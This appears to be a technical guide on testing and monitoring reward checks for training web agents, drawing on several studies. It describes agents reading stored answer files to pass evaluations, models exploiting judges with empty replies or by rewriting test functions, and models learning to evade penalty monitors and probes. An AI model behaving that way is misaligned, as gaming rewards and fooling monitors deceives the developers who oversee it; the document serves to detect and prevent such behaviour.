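In *StoreBench*, Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) require their reward to pass a test with scripted agents before they use it. The agent they train or evaluate runs a simulated clothing shop through 29 software tools instead of a browser. For every combination of task and random seed, they run six scripts, including one that does nothing and a sensible rule-based shopkeeper. Another script, the exploiter, tries every way of cheating that they have found and closed, and they reject the task if it outscores an honest script. The exploiter averaged 0.04, while the scripts that traded honestly averaged between 0.46 and 0.76.

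To build the exploiter, Raghuvanshi and colleagues examined 756 earlier runs and searched the code for loopholes. They closed each loophole, wrote a test that fails if it reopens, and added the trick to the script. A web developer could similarly add a script for every new way of passing the check without an answer.

Scripts can also test whether a reward that gives partial credit ranks runs correctly. A StoreBench script that attends every working period but never acts scores 0.10, because a tenth of the reward is for attendance. A milestone reward similarly gives run B credit for opening the order, and the developer should know how much before training starts.

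### Tasks that nobody can pass

A script tests only the tricks its author thought of. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a complementary test called a canary, a task whose stored answer no honest agent could produce. If an agent passes it, either the check is faulty or the agent has found the answer file.

Wahi found the idea by accident. One of 47 contract-review tasks had a faulty reference answer that required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Agents that could read files found saved results from earlier evaluations, copied the expected answers and scored 47 out of 47. The same agent scored 68.1% after Wahi removed its tools and the saved files.

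For a web agent, the developer could ask the order question with a stored answer of $73.15, an amount that appears nowhere in the shop. A rule that checks only the page address would still pass any agent that opened the order, which shows that the rule doesn't compare amounts. The developer should run such canaries only in evaluation, because in training they would reward agents for cheating.

Error handling needs a test too. In one of Wahi's systems, a program that rewrote a judge's instructions deleted the scoring rubric, and the judge began returning text that the scoring software couldn't read. The software silently substituted a middling score of 3. Because that was closer to the human scores than the judge's own ratings, the system adopted the broken instructions as an improvement. Missing or unreadable evidence should produce a reward of 0 or remove the run from training. Yang and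 colleagues give a reward of 0 without calling the judge when the agent gives no final answer. This catches an empty reply, but the judge still has to reject a reply such as "Done".

### Altering a run that works

The next test makes one change at a time to a run known to be correct. Froger and colleagues tested their Gaia2 verifier this way. They altered a task's correct sequence of actions in ways they knew would either keep it correct or make it incorrect, then compared the verifier's verdicts with the expected ones.

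For run A, harmless changes include scrolling twice, reaching the order through the search box, replying in a full sentence, or going back to the front page before answering. Harmful changes include swapping two digits, deleting the answer, reporting the total of the previous order, or answering before opening the order. Because each altered run differs from run A in only one respect, a wrong verdict shows which difference the reward mishandles.

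Froger and colleagues note that the tests catch only behaviour that someone anticipated and that the altered runs may not resemble anything a real agent would do, so they also had people label 450 real runs. The verifier's recall on these runs, the share of good runs it accepted, was 0.95 with the language model they had developed it on and 0.89 with either of two others. Precision barely changed. A developer who switches the model behind a judge should repeat the test, even if the instructions stay the same.

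Altered runs can't reveal a wrong reference answer, because the developer builds them from that answer. If the latest order in the shop is no longer the one for $41.90, every altered run will still get the expected verdict. Arunkumar and colleagues measured a similar fault in a verifier for access rules. When they removed one rule from the verifier's copy, the verifier gave the wrong decision in 10.1% of all possible cases, and an audit could detect this only by using the true rules.

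They also used answers constructed for 60 cases to calculate, before any training, how often each flawed verifier ranks a worse answer above a better one and whether it is too generous on average. The verifier that the model later exploited by over-citing was too generous and ranked 20.8% of pairs wrongly. This audit, together with a short pilot to see how soon the reward reached its maximum, predicted the kind of failure across nine training set-ups, but not its severity.

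### Labelling runs that passed

Real agents make mistakes that nobody scripts, so people also have to label a sample of real runs, including runs that the check passed. The human audit of WebArena-Lite covered only rejected runs, so it could find false negatives but not false positives.

Error estimates also have to weight the passed and rejected runs by the size of each group. Suppose a check passes 300 of 1,000 runs, and reviewers label 100 from each group. They find 10 failures among the passed runs and 5 successes among the rejected ones. This implies about 30 false positives among all 300 passes and 35 false negatives among all 700 rejections. The 1,000 runs therefore contain about 695 true failures and 305 true successes, so the false positive rate is 30 ÷ 695, or 4.3%, and the false negative rate is 35 ÷ 305, or 11.5%. The false positive rate differs from the share of passed runs that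 failed, which is 10% here and will be higher for a weaker agent.

Reviewers should record their labels before they see the check's verdict, so that it can't sway them.

### How many runs to label

If reviewers label *n* truly failed runs and the check has passed none of them, the false positive rate could still be above zero. With a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no false positives is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

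(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So 60 failed runs without a false positive put the rate below about 5%, and 300 put it below 1%.

The count refers to failed runs, so the reviewers need about 120 runs to get 60 failures if the agent succeeds half the time, and about 600 if it succeeds 90% of the time. A single false positive among 60 failures raises the upper bound on the false-positive rate from about 5% to nearly 8%. Bringing it back to 5% would take 93 failures in total, with no second false positive.

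The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Sixty attempts at the order question provide much evidence about its check but none about the check for a refund request. Tasks made from one template aren't independent either. If a developer picks 60 of WebArena's 241 templates, inspects one task from each, and finds no faulty rule, as many as 5% of the templates, or about 12, could still have one.

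How low the bound should be depends on the kind of error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) added random errors to the rewards of a code-writing model. Error rates up to 20% lowered its performance by no more than about one percentage point, and 30% lowered it by about two, although the uncertainty ranges include larger losses.

Errors that an agent can cause on purpose are more dangerous, and a small sample may miss them. If a trick appears in one run in 1,000, an audit of 300 runs has a 74% chance of missing it. But the 54,000 runs that Yang and colleagues collected would contain about 54 examples, and training would reinforce each one the check accepted. The false positive rate can also rise during training, as Egashira and colleagues found, so the 3 ÷ *n* bound applies only to the agent that produced the audited runs.

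### Predicting which loophole the agent will find

In November 2026, Lyu, Zhao and Qin, in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), tested whether an audit could identify the loophole that a model would exploit first. They reasoned that training can reinforce a trick only if the model tries it and the judge accepts it. They called the expected number of accepted attempts per training step the trick's exposure:

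exposure = *N* × (share of responses that use the trick) × (share of those that the judge accepts),

where *N* is the number of responses per step, 256 in their experiments.

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5B model with GRPO on mathematics problems, with one of seven language-model judges as the only source of reward. They studied 14 worthless replies that judges sometimes accept, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". The untrained model gave such replies in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers first taught it to produce them by replacing between 0.3% and 4% of its practice examples with each reply.

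The model exploited a judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The trick that took hold first had the highest exposure in all 12, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only six and the one the model used most often in only two. Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions before ten further runs, and nine were right. In the tenth, the judge accepted the predicted trick only slightly more often than the model's ordinary answers, so training reinforced it only weakly.

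Every case of exploitation involved hard problems. When a model rarely succeeds honestly, a trick that passes the check is often the only rewarded attempt in its group, so it gets a large advantage. In these experiments, that advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. Web tasks with many steps are also hard for models to complete honestly.

For the order question, a developer could estimate exposure from a few hundred runs of the starting agent. Suppose 18% of runs stop on the order's page without giving the right amount. The address rule accepts all of them, so with 256 runs per step the exposure is 256 × 0.18 × 1, or about 46 false rewards per step. If the check instead looked only for "41.90" in the answer, and the agent listed every total in one run in 1,000, that trick would have an exposure of about 0.26. In the main runs, no trick with an exposure below 1.92 took hold,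 so the address rule is clearly the fault to repair first, even though each check accepts its trick every time.

The 1.92 threshold comes from one small model that practised known tricks before training, so it may not carry over to web agents. Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a second trick, which the judge accepted more often, later replaced the first, so it is risky for developers to leave a rare trick unrepaired for long.

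### Watching the training run

During training, the developer needs a second measure of success that the agent isn't trained on. The developer can save a fixed share of runs at regular intervals and score them with a stronger check, such as a database query, a more capable judge or a person. If the training reward keeps rising while the stronger check's score levels off or falls, the agent is probably exploiting the reward.

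Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the weak judge's scores on a fixed set of 300 questions with those of a stronger check, a panel of three frontier models. The weak judge's score was highest at or near the last checkpoint, so a developer watching only that score would have had no reason to stop training.

The panel's method needs three model calls for each criterion and question, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a signal that takes less compute. They let the model see the rubric while it wrote an answer, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write that answer without the rubric. This gap shrinks as training teaches the model to meet the rubric unaided. It stopped shrinking at about the same time that training against the weak judge stopped improving the answers. Nobody has yet tried the signal on a web agent.

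A web developer can also count specific behaviours with simple rules:

- runs that stop as soon as the right page opens
- replies to a question about an amount that contain no amount, or several
- replies with a value that appeared on no page the agent opened
- tasks on which every attempt suddenly passes

The counts need a baseline, since an agent that learns shorter routes will also stop earlier. An honest mistake can look like an attempt to cheat. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a record-keeping task in which an agent could inflate its visible score. Kezendirane then asked models to identify the runs where the agent had tried to do so, from a sample of 14 such runs and 35 honest failures.

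| Monitor | Attempts caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model, one prompt | 4 | 0 |
| 8B model, another prompt | 13 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

Rewording the prompt only traded missed exploits for false alarms. The stronger model did better, but it missed all 25 examples of an exploit that its instructions didn't name, even though it usually described the agent's actions correctly. The fixed rules did best because Kezendirane had written them for the known exploits. A developer needs rules for known exploits and occasional human review for the rest.

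### Penalising what the monitor catches

A monitor that can recognise bad runs can also be used to lower their reward. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this in three settings with a 4B model, repeating each experiment ten times. In the main setting, the model wrote code and could cheat by replacing the function that tested the code. The monitor was either a language-model judge or a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input.

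With a simple penalty, the model still learned to cheat in most runs, and it also learned to avoid detection. In runs with the judge, the share of cheating answers that had an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and these explanations made the judge more likely to miss the cheating. In runs with the probe, the model first learned kinds of cheating that the probe already missed, and later its internal activity changed so that the probe no longer responded.

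Wong and colleagues also built artificial monitors that were wrong at random. One with 70% accuracy did at least as well as the realistic monitors, because its errors had no pattern that the model could learn. Accuracy measured before training was therefore a poor predictor of how well a monitor would work in training. Four judges scored about the same on a fixed test set, but the more capable ones held up better in training.

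A second judge used for monitoring may share the first one's weaknesses. The judge used for the penalty lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on the first three training runs, and three other judges not used in that training lost between 30 and 34 points on the same answers. The independent check is safer if it uses a different kind of evidence, so a database query is a better check on a language-model judge than another language model is.

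A stronger penalty suppressed cheating more often but also increased evasion. With the largest penalty, scaled to the monitor's suspicion, 40% of training runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. Dropping flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them stopped the model from changing its internal activity to fool the probe, but some models still found ways to cheat. With the judges, dropping flagged attempts instead of penalising them made no difference.

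The most successful changes were a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging and, in some settings, easier tasks. In a biography-writing task where the model earned reward by inventing facts, these changes to the judge cut the rate of cheating by 86.2 percentage points, to about its level before training. The best probe cut it by only 9 points. Wong and colleagues conclude that monitoring can't replace a well-designed task. For run B, the developer should make the check read the answer instead of penalising agents that write "Done".

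### The cost of a stricter check

Every method for reducing false positives rejects some good runs. Hu and colleagues describe ZeroGUI, which asks a judge several times and passes a run only if every verdict is positive. Suppose the judge passes 20% of failures and rejects 10% of successes, and its errors are independent. Requiring three positive verdicts out of three cuts the false positive rate to 0.8% but raises the false negative rate to 27%.

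This helps some training methods more than others. If one run in ten truly succeeds, the share of passed runs that are real successes rises from 33% to 91%, a large gain when the agent is trained to imitate its successes. For GRPO, the strength of the signal, 1 − *FP* − *FN*, rises only from 0.70 to 0.72. Both gains would be smaller in practice because the same judge tends to repeat its mistakes.

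False negatives are also rarely spread evenly. A strict check that rejects every full-sentence answer teaches the agent to reply with a bare number, which is harmless. But a check that rejects every run longer than 20 steps, perhaps because the judge misses evidence in long runs, teaches the agent to give up on long tasks. After tightening a check, the developer should repeat the tests on altered good runs and compare rejection rates by task type and run length.

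### Auditing the address rule

The table shows how the scripts and altered runs score under the address rule for the order question and under a repaired check. The repaired check requires the answer to contain exactly one amount, $41.90, and the agent to have opened the order first.

| Test run | Should it pass? | Address rule | Repaired check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | No | Fail | Fail |
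| Run B, "Done" on the order's page | No | **Pass** | Fail |
| Run D, answers without browsing | No | Fail | Fail |
| Lists every total with the order open | No | **Pass** | Fail |
| Run A | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Run A, answer in a full sentence | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Run A, returns to the front page to answer | Yes | **Fail** | Pass |
| Run C, digits swapped | No | **Pass** | Fail |
| Run A, answer changed to "It was not $41.90" | No | **Pass** | **Pass** |

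The verdicts in bold are wrong. The address rule gets five of the nine tests wrong, and the repaired check gets one wrong. A separate field that accepts only an amount would fix that error, provided the request tells the agent to use it. Another useful test changes the order's total in the shop to $57.30, updates the reference, and runs a script that opens the order but still answers "$41.90". A check that still used the old reference would wrongly pass this script.

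Reviewing real runs leads to the same diagnosis. In the example above, the address rule passes 28 of 100 early runs, and 18 of those 28 are false positives. Reviewers who look only at the 72 rejections will find no mistakes and may conclude that the rule is perfect. If they instead check three of the 28 passed runs at random, they have a 96% chance of finding at least one false positive.

The repaired check should reject all 90 failures. That would put the upper bound on its false positive rate at about 3.3%, but only for this question and this agent. The other tasks made from the same template need their own tests.

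If the developer had trained on the address rule anyway, the widening gap between the measured and true success rates would have revealed the fault. In the same example, that gap grows from 18 points to 64 once the agent always reaches the page. But 64% of passed runs are false both at the start and at the end, so an alarm that responds only to a rise in that share would never go off. The developer also has to set a limit on the share itself.
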